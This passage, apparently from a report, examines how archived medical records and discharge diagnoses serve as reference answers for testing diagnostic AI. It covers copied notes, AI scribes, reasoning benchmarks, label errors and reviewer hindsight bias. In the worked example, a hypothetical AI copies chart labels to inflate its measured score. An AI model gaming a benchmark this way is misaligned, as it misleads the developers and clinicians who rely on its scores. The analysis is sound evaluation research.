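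Even when a note records a suspicion, the clinician may have copied it from an earlier note, possibly one written by someone else. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed 104 million notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier notes. About half of the duplicated text came from the same author and half from other people. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports that clinicians at one academic medical centre in 2018 typed only 29.4% of the text in an average outpatient note. Templates supplied 55.9%, and the rest was copied. If "possible pneumonia" appears in a patient's notes four days running, four doctors may each have considered the diagnosis, or one doctor may have considered it on the first day and the later notes may repeat that entry.

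### Notes drafted by AI

An ambient AI scribe drafts a note from the audio of a consultation, and the clinician is supposed to check and sign it. MIMIC-IV's records stop in 2022, before such tools were common, but test cases built from newer records will increasingly contain AI-drafted text.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and other AI reviewers then tried to refute each reported error. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two clinicians checked 33 of the surviving errors without knowing how the AI reviewers had ruled, and upheld 32. But on a sample of the same notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on how strict the reviewers were.

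Some of these errors would mislead a reader about what the doctor did. Two of the three products added physical examinations to notes of telephone consultations. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not, and the scribe still wrote an examination section describing the rash.

Scribes can also misstate how sure the clinician was. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of AI drafts with the final versions at University of California clinics. When clinicians reworded drafts, they added words of doubt to 4,803 sections where the original wording had none, and removed all such words from 3,135. They most often replaced "likely" with "possibly". About 90% of sections had no edit of this kind, either because the draft was right or because nobody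 corrected it. Added words of doubt don't always mean the clinician was unsure, since clinicians in earlier interviews described phrases such as "low suspicion" as a form of legal protection.

The reasons for a decision are especially easy to lose because doctors don't usually say them aloud. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (2026) quotes an online discussion about an AI-written discharge summary. The summary listed the patient's new drugs but did not explain why the hospital had chosen an unusual combination of painkillers or state whether the patient had had a seizure. One anecdote doesn't show how common the problem is, but some clinicians in England noticed it too. According to *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (2026), they found that the scribe had difficulty capturing the reasoning behind their questions,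 so they began to voice their thoughts during the consultation.

This habit could make future records a better source on clinicians' reasoning than older ones. But a doctor speaking in front of a patient may leave out the most frightening possibility. The editorial *AI Scribes* (2026) argues that handing the writing to a scribe could also alter the reasoning itself, because clinicians form and test hypotheses while they write.

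### When a suspicion reaches the file

A doctor may suspect a disease for some time before naming it in the notes. This delay affects any study that claims an AI system would have thought of the diagnosis sooner. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make this claim for RaDaR, an LLM they trained on rare diseases, in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*.

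Researchers took the records of 113 patients from two Beijing hospitals whose doctors had eventually diagnosed a rare disease. They gave RaDaR each patient's file as it stood after each visit and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses. They looked for the first sign in the file that a doctor suspected the right disease, and ended the last set of notes given to RaDaR just before it. RaDaR listed the disease at an earlier visit than the doctors' first recorded suspicion in 61% of cases and at the same visit in 26%. On average, it was ahead by 1.62 visits, or 1.87 months.

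Let M be the date on which the model first lists the disease, W the date on which the suspicion first appears in the file, and T the date on which the doctor first had it. The study measures W − M, but the model's lead over the doctor's own thinking is

T − M = (W − M) − (W − T)

If the model's answer comes eight weeks before the doctor's written suspicion, but the doctor took three weeks to write that suspicion down, the model's real lead is five weeks. Most of RaDaR's early answers came only one or two visits before the doctors' written suspicion, so even a short delay in writing would mean that many of them came no earlier than the doctors' own suspicion.

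Chen and colleagues partly allow for this. They count a doctor as having suspected a disease if the doctor ordered a highly specific test for it, such as an antibody test for the bacterium that causes cat-scratch disease, even if no note names the disease. They don't count broad tests such as whole-genome sequencing, because these don't point to any one disease. The rule is sensible, but a doctor may well order sequencing with a particular disease in mind. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers asked the model for a list of possible diseases at every visit, but nobody asked the doctors for one. If asked, some doctors might have included the right disease in a list of ten at the first visit.

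### Asking the doctors

Zwaan and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in the care of patients who came to five Dutch hospitals with shortness of breath. They reviewed the patients' records and also asked the clinicians how they had reasoned.

Doctors who decided to admit one of these patients filled in a short form listing the possible causes and how likely each one was. After the patients had gone home, experienced specialists in internal medicine reviewed the records of 248 patients, comparing each with a description of good practice that seven specialists had agreed on beforehand. For each stage of information-gathering, from the history to the scans, they judged whether the doctor had collected the right information and interpreted it correctly. A researcher then asked the doctors who had treated the patient to explain the apparent faults, and a fault counted only if what they said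 did not contradict it.

The interviews were necessary because the same gap in a file can have different causes. If a test is missing, the doctor may have ticked the wrong box on the form, forgotten the test, believed that another test would answer the question, or known that it was needed and skipped it. The study classifies these as four kinds of error, and only the mistaken belief about which test to use is a fault in medical reasoning.

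Zwaan and colleagues acknowledged that no objective standard exists for the best way to investigate breathlessness, so the agreed description of how to do it was only expert opinion. They also noted that the reviewers' judgements were partly subjective and that the records might not contain enough to reveal every fault. Hindsight could influence the reviewers, although Zwaan and colleagues thought this unlikely in most cases because most of the faults had done no harm.

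Some of the interviews took place eight months after the patient went home, and a doctor asked to explain a decision after so long may give a plausible reason instead of the real one. The form filled in at admission is better evidence, though by then the doctor had often seen the first results.

### Reasoning written to fit the answer

Interviewing doctors about thousands of cases is impractical, so some developers have an LLM write the reasoning instead. To train RaDaR, Chen and colleagues gave another LLM, DeepSeek-R1, a description of each patient and asked for a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. They kept the reasoning if the right disease was among its answers. Otherwise, they told it the diagnosis, asked it to reflect and write out its reasoning again, and kept the corrected version. This produced 153,836 reasoning chains, some from published case reports and some from synthetic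 cases.

Suppose an LLM received the invented woman's discharge summary and the word "appendicitis". It might write that pain moving from the navel to the lower right suggests appendicitis, that the fever and raised white cells support this, and that the CT scan confirms it. Each step is medically sound. The explanation resembles Doctor B's reasoning and contains nothing that worried Doctor A, but the LLM had no evidence about which of them treated her, and many lines of reasoning could lead from the same findings to the same diagnosis. The summary also left out her late period, so the LLM could not have known that an ectopic pregnancy had to be ruled out.

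Such a chain also does not show how the LLM would solve the case on its own. When DeepSeek-R1 had to be told the diagnosis, its own reasoning had led to a different answer. The automatic check tested only whether the correct disease was among the final answers, so a chain with a faulty intermediate step could pass.

Reconstructed chains of reasoning are still a defensible standard for testing whether an AI system reasons well. The standard need not record what one doctor actually thought, just as a mathematical proof need not include its author's false starts. The doctor's reasoning may also have been poor. Zwaan and colleagues point out that faulty reasoning often still reaches the right diagnosis, and that sound reasoning can miss an unusual disease.

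The defence works only if each step relies on what was known at that point, clinicians check the steps as well as the conclusion, and the scoring allows for other sound routes. A chain that jumps straight to appendicitis fails as a standard even if every statement in it is true, because a careful doctor would have ruled out an ectopic pregnancy first. Even a chain that meets these conditions is not evidence of what the treating doctor thought, so matching it does not show that an agent reasons like that doctor.

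### Judgements made before the answer

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) comes close to meeting these conditions. The benchmark uses emergency department records from a large US academic hospital, including the emergency physicians' notes, which MIMIC-IV lacks. For 194 cases, a physician wrote a series of questions in the style of a script concordance test, a format from medical education. Each case lists three to five possible diagnoses and adds new evidence step by step. At each step, the person or model being tested rates how the evidence changes the likelihood of a diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Two emergency physicians rated every step independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

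In the invented woman's case, the negative pregnancy test might earn −2 for ectopic pregnancy and +1 for appendicitis. The score for a model's ratings is a weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = |i − j| / 4

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of times the physicians chose rating i and the model chose j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. A model that answers +2 where the physicians chose +1 gets a penalty of 1/4, and one that answers +2 where they chose −2 gets the full penalty of 1. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

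OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, scored highest at 0.69, and the newer GPT-5.2 scored 0.68. Mehandru and colleagues also show a case in which a version of GPT-5.2 reached the right diagnosis after revising its assessment in the wrong direction. A score based only on the final answer would not reflect that error.

When the models also received the physicians' written explanation for each step, o4-mini's score rose to 0.81. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models had the medical knowledge but struggled to apply it in sequence. They acknowledge that the explanations may also have pointed the models towards the answer. One of their examples does this explicitly by describing a blood clot in the lung as the least likely diagnosis.

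ER-Reason uses the judgement of physicians who read the case later as its standard, so it does not recover the treating doctor's thoughts either. The two physicians chose exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time, so there is no single correct set of ratings. The benchmark also leaves out bed shortages, staffing and hospital rules, which could explain some of what a doctor like B does.

The clinicopathological conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1923 record an expert's full argument. Before the final diagnosis is revealed, the expert explains to colleagues which diseases could account for a real patient's history and early results. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, built CPC-Bench from 7,102 of these cases. One of its ten tasks breaks the expert's discussion into items,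 each giving a diagnosis, a piece of evidence and whether the evidence counts for or against that diagnosis. A model must produce its own items from the same case. It is scored on recall, the share of the expert's items it also found, and precision, the share of its own items that match the expert's.

These discussions come much closer to reasoning under uncertainty than a discharge summary does, because the expert has to commit to an argument without being told the answer. But the experts prepare their presentations in advance, and the cases are carefully selected. Buckley and colleagues describe the discussions as an idealized form of reasoning. Some of the experts had also treated the patient or already knew the diagnosis.

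Buckley and colleagues removed such cases when they tested whether physicians could tell an expert's discussion from one written by their AI system, CaBot. For this test, CaBot ran on OpenAI's o3. Five physicians read pairs of discussions, one by an expert and one by CaBot, and failed to identify the author in 46 of 62 judgements, which is worse than guessing. One physician praised CaBot's text for its "human speech patterns" and thought the expert's text sounded like AI.

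## The final diagnosis as the correct answer

Most benchmarks score only the final diagnosis, not the doctor's reasoning. This works well for the invented woman with appendicitis, because a surgeon removed her appendix and saw the hole in it. Few diagnoses are confirmed this firmly. A more typical patient arrives with a cough and a fever, gets antibiotics for suspected pneumonia and goes home feeling better. "Pneumonia" then becomes the correct answer in the test case, although the patient may have had bronchitis that would have cleared up without antibiotics. If so, the benchmark will mark an AI system wrong for correctly answering "bronchitis".

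### From billing code to autopsy

Researchers can choose from six main kinds of reference standard. This table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, but the order depends on the disease. For example, an autopsy can confirm a blood clot in the lung but not a migraine.

| Reference standard | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Billing code | Almost nothing, since every hospital stay already has codes | Diseases that nobody wrote down, and differences that the code list ignores |
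| Discharge diagnosis | Little, since software can extract it from the summary | Whatever the hospital's doctors got wrong or never considered |
| Expert panel | Specialists' time for every case | Facts that are not in the file |
| Later follow-up | Months of waiting, and access to other hospitals' files | Patients who go elsewhere, and illnesses that clear up without a diagnosis |
| Tissue or surgical finding | An invasive procedure | Patients who never needed the procedure, and diseases that leave no visible trace |
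| Autopsy | A pathologist's work and the family's consent | Everyone who survived |

The stronger standards cover fewer patients. Every stay has codes, but only some patients have an operation or a biopsy, and those patients differ from the rest. This leads to verification bias, the distortion that arises when only some patients receive the test that establishes the diagnosis.

An expert panel can correct a careless label, but it usually works from the same file as everyone else, and experts disagree. In Tran, Tham and colleagues' *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* (2026), an emergency physician and a research fellow with a nursing background separately judged the codes that staff had given to 300 emergency visits in Tasmania. They chose the same rating on a five-level scale for 208 visits (69.3%). Of those 208 codes, they considered 66.8% correct and 4.3% clearly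 wrong. Most of the others were too general, or the file contained too little information to judge them. These figures exclude the 92 visits on which the reviewers disagreed, which were probably harder to label, so the codes may be less accurate overall.

Follow-up works best for diseases that get worse without treatment. If a patient sent home with a diagnosis of indigestion returns two days later with a heart attack, the first diagnosis was probably wrong. If the patient never returns, they may have recovered, gone to another hospital or died at home.

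### Errors in billing codes

Studies of code accuracy mostly report sensitivity, the share of patients with a disease whose file has the code for it, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease whose file lacks the code. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 280 such studies. The middle half of the results ran from 44.0% to 91.4% for sensitivity and from 90.0% to 99.6% for specificity. Files therefore often lack the code for a disease the patient has, but few patients without a disease have the code for it.

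Sensitivity varies widely even within one branch of medicine. The middle half of the results ran from 37.0% to 96.0% for digestive diseases, which include all four diseases in Hager and colleagues' benchmark, and from 70.4% to 99.9% for cancers.

These figures may be too favourable, because more than half of the studies checked the codes against medical charts. If a doctor wrote the wrong diagnosis and the coder copied it, the code counted as correct. Campbell and colleagues rated 44.6% of the studies as having a high risk of bias in their reference standard.

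The first-listed diagnosis is often more reliable than the rest. In *The predictive value of ICD-10 diagnostic coding*, a check of 950 codes in the Danish national patient register, patients' records confirmed 98.0% of first-listed codes for a set of serious conditions. For a quarter of the hospital contacts, the reviewers needed the full record because the discharge summary didn't contain enough information. The study checked only codes that were present, so it doesn't measure how many patients had one of these conditions without a code. Payment rules also seem to affect accuracy. According to *Systematic review of discharge coding accuracy* (2012), the accuracy of primary diagnoses in Britain rose from 73.8% to 96.0% after a 2002 reform tied hospital payments to recorded activity.

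The best evidence on missing diagnosis codes at the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV comes from MIMIC-III, an older database of its intensive care patients. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, ran a text-reading program over the lists of diagnoses in the discharge summaries and compared its findings with the hospital's codes. They estimate that some of the most common codes were missing in up to 35% of the cases where they belonged. Two people, one of them a qualified coder, checked 1,580 diagnoses that the program had found but the hospital's coders had not recorded, and judged 87.9% of them correct. One reason for the missing codes is that coders may not infer a disease from a test result if no clinician wrote its name.

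The error rate of a diagnostic code depends on what researchers check it against. *Developing International Classification of Disease code definitions*, a Canadian study of 181 charts, checked codes against two standards, the physician's diagnosis and a set of formal clinical criteria. Of the patients coded with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that causes spreading weakness, 92.5% had it according to their physicians but only 68.0% according to the criteria. Of those coded with acute kidney injury, 80.6% had it according to their physicians and 100% according to the criteria. Neither standard was consistently stricter, though the numbers of patients were small.

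### What autopsies find

A discharge diagnosis avoids coding errors, but it can still include the doctor's mistakes. Autopsies provide the clearest evidence of how often doctors are wrong. In studies published between 1966 and 2002, a median of 23.5% of autopsies (range 4.1% to 49.8%) revealed a major error, meaning that doctors had missed a disease that was a primary cause of death. A median of 9.0% revealed a class I error, meaning that the correct diagnosis might have changed the outcome.

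Newer figures are only a little lower. Marcoen, Blot and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical vs. autopsy diagnostic discrepancies in the intensive care unit*, combined 42 studies covering 6,305 autopsies and found major missed diagnoses in 19.3% and class I errors in 6.5%. The class I rate had not changed over time. Rates at individual hospitals vary widely. *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings* reports errors about the cause of death in 10.1% of autopsies at an intensive care unit that autopsied over half of the patients who died there. At a Colombian hospital, Franco, Barbosa and Redondo (2024), in *Concordance between clinical diagnoses and autopsies anatomopathological findings*, found major discrepancies in 47 of 82 autopsies (57.3%).

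These studies don't show that a fifth of all discharge diagnoses are wrong, because they cover only patients who died, many of whom were too ill or died too soon for a full work-up. Doctors may also request autopsies for the patients who puzzled them most, but this selection seems to explain only part of the error rate. *Overestimation of clinical diagnostic performance caused by low necropsy rates* (Shojania, Burton and colleagues) compares a British intensive care unit that autopsied 8% of the patients who died there with a Belgian one that autopsied 93%. The British unit found important missed diagnoses in 39% of autopsies and the Belgian unit in 26%. If selection were the main cause, the Belgian figure should have been much lower.

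*Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis* (Khaba, Maaga and Kgokong, 2026) lists 51 patients from a South African hospital whose diagnoses contained major errors. Doctors had diagnosed one patient with tuberculosis of the lungs, but the autopsy found lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Another patient's supposed stomach infection turned out to be a disease caused by blood clots. A benchmark based on the first patient's record without the autopsy would have accepted "tuberculosis" as the correct answer and marked "lymphoma" wrong.

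Most hospitals never find out about such errors. *The autopsy is not dead* reports that 40% to 60% of US hospital deaths were followed by an autopsy in the 1970s, compared with less than 5% now. Missed diseases therefore go uncounted, and doctors look more accurate than they are. Shojania and colleagues show how large this effect can be in a series of patients with aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Doctors had diagnosed 77 of them before death, and pathologists found six more at autopsy, which suggests that the doctors caught 77 out of 83, or 93%. But the hospital autopsied only 14% of the patients who died. If doctors missed dissections at the same rate in the rest, they missed about 6 ÷ 0.14 = 43 patients. The researchers reduced this to 16 to allow for doctors choosing the more doubtful cases for autopsy, which gives a corrected sensitivity of a little over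 82%.

The same method lowered the figure for active tuberculosis from 96% to 83%, with a plausible range of 42% to 91%. The range is wide because autopsies are too rare to give a precise estimate of missed cases.

Autopsies can be wrong too. Franco and colleagues treat the autopsy as a second fallible opinion and measure how well it agrees with the doctors' diagnosis. Examining the organs only by eye may also miss findings. *Discrepancies between clinical and autopsy diagnosis*, a review and meta-analysis, found that pathologists could identify more than 20% of unexpected findings, including 5% of the major ones, only by examining tissue under a microscope.

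### A thousand patients

The effect of an imperfect reference standard on an AI system's score is easy to calculate. Suppose that 1,000 patients are tested and 10% have a disease. The chart label has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The AI finds more of the cases, with a sensitivity of 90%, but raises more false alarms, with a specificity of 95%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that among patients with the disease, and among those without it, the AI is as likely to be wrong when the chart is right as when the chart is wrong.

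| True state | Chart label | Patients | AI says yes | AI says no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Yes | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Disease | No | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| No disease | Yes | 18 | 0.9 | 17.1 |
| No disease | No | 882 | 44.1 | 837.9 |

The researchers can't see the first column. They count 98 patients with a "yes" in the chart, of whom the AI identified 72.9, and report a sensitivity of 72.9 ÷ 98 = 74%, although the true figure is 90%. The AI also found 18 of the 20 patients whose disease the chart missed, but the researchers count all 18 as false alarms.

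The 20 missed patients are not what lowers the measured sensitivity. Among the 80 patients whose disease the chart recorded correctly, the AI found 72, which is exactly 90%. The damage comes from the 18 healthy patients with a false label, because the AI correctly says "no" to nearly all of them and each "no" counts as a miss. Let v be the share of the chart's "yes" labels that are true, here 80 ÷ 98 = 0.816. Then:

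measured sensitivity = v × (true sensitivity) + (1 − v) × (1 − true specificity)

= 0.816 × 0.90 + 0.184 × 0.05 = 0.74

An AI that made no errors would have a measured sensitivity of only 82%. The problem is worse for rare diseases because there are more healthy people to mislabel as sick. If 1% of the patients had the disease and everything else stayed the same, the AI's measured sensitivity would fall to about 29%.

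Real labels can be less accurate than those in this example. *Characteristics of influenza, SARS-CoV-2, and RSV surveillance systems that utilise ICD-coded data* includes a Berlin children's hospital whose influenza codes were 38.8% sensitive and 98.0% specific against laboratory tests. If 10% of the patients had influenza, the same AI would score about 63% against those codes.

Suppose a second AI simply copies every chart label. Its measured sensitivity and specificity are both 100%, but it actually finds only 80 of the 100 patients with the disease and wrongly diagnoses 18 patients who don't have it. The benchmark still ranks it far above the first AI on sensitivity, although the first AI finds 90 of the 100.

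Partial copying also distorts the score and can lead developers to mistake a decline in sensitivity for progress. If the first AI repeated the chart's label for a random half of the patients and used its own judgement for the rest, its measured sensitivity would rise from 74% to 87%, while its true sensitivity would fall from 90% to 85%.

### Evidence that set the diagnosis

An AI system can repeat the mistakes in a recorded diagnosis without seeing that diagnosis. This can happen through incorporation bias, which arises when doctors used the evidence being tested to make the diagnosis that serves as the correct answer. Suppose researchers test an AI on chest X-ray reports and use the discharge diagnosis as the correct answer. In one case, the radiologist reported a shadow on the patient's lung and the doctors diagnosed pneumonia because of it, but the shadow was caused by a blood clot. An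 AI that reads the report and answers "pneumonia" makes the same mistake as the doctors and is marked correct.

Archived cases nearly always have some of this bias, because a fair test has to give the AI the evidence that the doctors had. The bias does little harm when the evidence is decisive, but when it is ambiguous, the score partly measures whether the AI reads it as the hospital's staff did. The invented woman's case is less prone to this bias because the surgeon's finding did not depend on the CT report. An autopsy can offer the same protection, but only if the pathologist works independently. In the intensive care study *Clinical diagnoses vs. autopsy findings in early deceased septic patients*, the pathologist received the suspected cause of death beforehand and could read the hospital record.

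A model trained to predict one hospital's diagnoses can also learn that hospital's recurring errors, and a test on other patients from the same hospital then counts those errors as correct.

### Several diagnoses, or none

The patients discussed so far each had one disease or none, but real inpatients often have many. *Towards Evaluating the Diagnostic Ability of LLMs* (Sarvari and Al-fagih, 2025) used 1,000 MIMIC-IV admissions with an average of 14.4 diagnostic codes each, and one patient had 39.

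A benchmark can ask for only the primary diagnosis, the main reason for the hospital stay, but the coder's choice of that diagnosis may be arbitrary. Taiwan's rules let coders name only one, and *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups* explains that if the hospital treated several diseases, choosing any of them was not considered an error. If a patient was treated for both heart failure and pneumonia and the coder chose pneumonia, an AI that answers "heart failure" may therefore be marked wrong.

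Two different diagnoses may also both be correct. In Khaba and colleagues' list, the doctors had diagnosed one patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, but the autopsy found bacterial meningitis. Infections often trigger ketoacidosis, so the doctors may have diagnosed it correctly but missed its cause.

Other patients leave without a settled diagnosis. Tran and colleagues cite Australian national figures showing that 27% of emergency visits, about 2.5 million in one year, have only a symptom or an abnormal finding as their main diagnosis. If a researcher treats "abdominal pain" as the correct answer for a patient sent home with that label, an AI that suspects early appendicitis is marked wrong, even if the patient returns with appendicitis the next day. Most benchmarks drop such patients because it is simpler, so they don't test whether a system can recognize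 that the evidence does not yet support a diagnosis.

### Deciding whether two names match

Once a case has a reference diagnosis, someone has to decide whether the AI's answer means the same thing. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" match. Whether "pneumonia" matches "pneumonia caused by pneumococcus" depends on how much precision the researchers want.

Two studies of MIMIC-IV records show how much such decisions affect the score. In *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding*, Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues (2025) gave five LLMs the complaint, medical and surgical history, laboratory results and imaging from 300 discharge summaries. They withheld the primary diagnosis and used it as the correct answer. They then used a language model called SciBERT to convert each LLM's diagnosis and the recorded one into lists of numbers,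 and accepted the LLM's diagnosis if the two lists had a similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, OpenAI's o3, the best model they tested, was correct for 90% of patients.

The researchers also asked for the matching ICD-9 codes, from an older edition of the disease catalogue, and o3 got these right for only 45.3% of patients. Part of the gap arises because recalling codes is a different skill from diagnosis, and a doctor who recognizes a disease may not know its code either. But the similarity rule is also generous. "Type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" differ by one character, so they could easily count as a match even though their treatments differ.

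Sarvari and Al-fagih removed the billing codes that an LLM could not reasonably infer from their data. The data had no medical history, physical examination or ECG, so a model could not detect, for example, an irregular heartbeat that only an ECG would show. They also removed codes for things that aren't diseases, such as homelessness. Of 14,403 codes, 7,604 remained. With access to a reference document of normal ranges for laboratory tests, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, found 7,586 of the remaining codes, or 99.8%.

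| Study and model | What counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues, o3 | Wording similar to the primary discharge diagnosis | 90% |
| Same patients and model | Matching ICD-9 code | 45.3% |
| Sarvari and Al-fagih, GPT-4o | An inferable condition or a closely related one | 99.8% |
| Same patients and model | The same matches, but with every removed code counted as a miss | 52.7% |

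The last figure is a recalculation (7,586 ÷ 14,403), and it understates the model's performance because it includes diagnoses such as homelessness, which nobody could make from a blood test. But 99.8% overstates it, because the model could list as many conditions as fitted into a long answer, with no penalty for wrong ones. Sarvari and Al-fagih explain that a condition missing from the bill may still be real, so they could not count false alarms fairly. The method also accepted a related disease when the data could not distinguish it from the recorded one. Another LLM, GPT-4 Turbo, graded the answers, and no clinician checked the grades, although three doctors had found the method reliable in an earlier study.

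Sarvari and Al-fagih defend their approach by pointing to the faults of a common alternative, which accepts any answer from the same broad category as the recorded code. One widely used set of categories groups uncomplicated type 1 and type 2 diabetes together, so an answer that confuses them counts as correct. It also separates chronic kidney disease from chronic kidney disease with high blood pressure, so a nearly correct answer counts as wrong. An LLM grader can take account of such details, but its decisions are harder to predict or reproduce. SDBench's rule at least bases the match on something that matters to the patient, which is whether their care would change.

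### The case for imperfect labels

Better labels are expensive. Searle and colleagues estimated that having two coders recode all 52,726 admissions in MIMIC-III would cost about $316,000 and take 115 weeks. Recoding would correct errors in the coding but not in the diagnoses themselves. Existing labels are free and cover hundreds of thousands of patients, including people with rare diseases who might be missing from a small, carefully checked dataset.

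Imperfect labels can also support a fair comparison between systems. A weaker AI than the one in the worked example might have a sensitivity of 85% and the same specificity. If both systems make errors unrelated to the chart's, their measured sensitivities are 74.4% for the stronger and 70.3% for the weaker. Both scores are well below the true values, but the better system still comes first, and the gap shrinks only from 5 percentage points to about 4. That may be enough for a researcher choosing which of two models to develop further.

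This defence fails when one system shares more of the chart's errors than the other, as the copying AI did. Training on the same hospital's labels is an obvious cause of shared errors.

The final diagnosis can also be unreliable for particular groups of patients. Campbell and colleagues cite a review in which the sensitivity of heart attack codes ranged from 36% to 94% and accuracy differed between men and women. If a hospital misses more heart attacks in women than in men, an AI that catches them will appear to raise false alarms, while an AI that misses the same cases will appear more precise.

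Label errors matter more as models improve. When Llama 2 diagnosed about half of Hager and colleagues' cases correctly, a few wrong labels made little difference. The larger models that Schwethelm and colleagues tested in late 2026 missed fewer than one case in five. The labels in that benchmark are probably better than those in the worked example, because medical tests can confirm the diseases it covers. But in some of the missed cases the model may have been right and the hospital wrong, and the score alone is not enough to tell these from the model's own mistakes.

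## Hindsight in the people and models that review a case

When a model's answer differs from the hospital's, a reviewer has to reread the case to decide which was right, usually knowing how it ended. That knowledge helps the reviewer establish what was wrong with the patient, but it makes it harder to judge what a doctor or an AI system should have suspected earlier.

Psychologists distinguish hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known, from outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when making it.

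Suppose the invented woman with appendicitis had come to the hospital at noon on Monday, when the pain was still around her navel, and the doctor had decided food poisoning was the most likely cause, sent her home and told her to return if the pain moved or got worse. She comes back on Wednesday with a perforated appendix. A reviewer who knows about the perforation and finds appendicitis obvious from the noon note shows hindsight bias if they would otherwise have called it one possibility among several. Another reviewer may accept that appendicitis looked unlikely at noon but still call the discharge bad care because the appendix burst. That reviewer shows outcome bias if they would have approved the same discharge for a patient who recovered.

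### Experiments with altered endings

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint in a healthcare quality journal, describes the classic 1975 experiment on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal or a patient's psychotherapy. Each event had four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups each read it with a final sentence that presented a different outcome as true, so three of these groups got a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

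The experiment had six versions, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely than students who had read no ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one comparison, students who had read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. The effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand, which is a concern for test cases about rare diseases.

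The endings also changed which facts seemed important. The passage about the war mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a scale of relevance from 1 to 7, students who thought the British had won gave this fact an average of 5.78. Those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11, and those with no ending gave it 4.28.

Hal Arkes and colleagues tried a similar design on 75 physicians in 1981. All read the same case history with four possible diagnoses. Some learned that one of the less likely diagnoses was correct, then estimated the probability they would have given it without knowing the answer. Their estimates were much higher than those of the physicians who didn't know it.

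*Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) is the best-known medical experiment on outcome bias. The researchers took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient, temporarily or permanently, and wrote a second version of each, identical except that a plausible injury of the opposite severity replaced the real one. Then 112 anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

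A single sentence about a patient's outcome can change how a reviewer rates a diagnostic decision. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 Dutch supervisors of trainee family doctors rated diagnostic decisions in six ambiguous cases. Only the last sentence, which gave the outcome, varied between versions of a case. On a scale where 5 or below out of 10 meant insufficient, decisions averaged 5.25 when the outcome was bad and 6.26 when it was good.

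In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) measured outcome bias and hindsight bias in the same cases. They gave 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, four written cases with a good ending, a bad ending or no ending. In the abdominal pain case, the bad ending was a perforated appendix.

| Case | Ending | Doctors who rated the care adequate | Estimated chance of a bad outcome |
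|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 88% | 20.0% |
| | None | 84% | 14.9% |
| | Bad | 44% | 32.4% |
| Trauma | Good | 43% | 31.5% |
| | None | 31% | 32.1% |
| | Bad | 9% | 43.5% |
| Chest pain | Good | 24% | 38.2% |
| | None | 8% | 49.2% |
| | Bad | 5% | 62.2% |

In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference to either judgement. Plaum and colleagues suggest that outcome bias may be weaker when the care is clearly excellent. In the chest pain case, which had the worst care of the four, ratings shifted mainly towards leniency instead, as a good outcome led more doctors to accept poor treatment.

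It is unclear whether senior reviewers would do better. Years of experience made no difference to the ratings in the Dutch study. However, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of an earlier experiment on medical decisions, cites work suggesting that seniority weakens outcome bias.

### How the ending shapes a test

Anyone who builds a test from an archived case has to choose the key findings, and Fischhoff's relevance ratings suggest that knowing the outcome will influence the choice. In the invented woman's case, a reviewer who knows about the appendix will probably leave out the late period. An AI system that asks about it and orders a pregnancy test may then get no credit, or lose points for an unnecessary test, even though the question was a good one given what was known at 22:00 on Monday.

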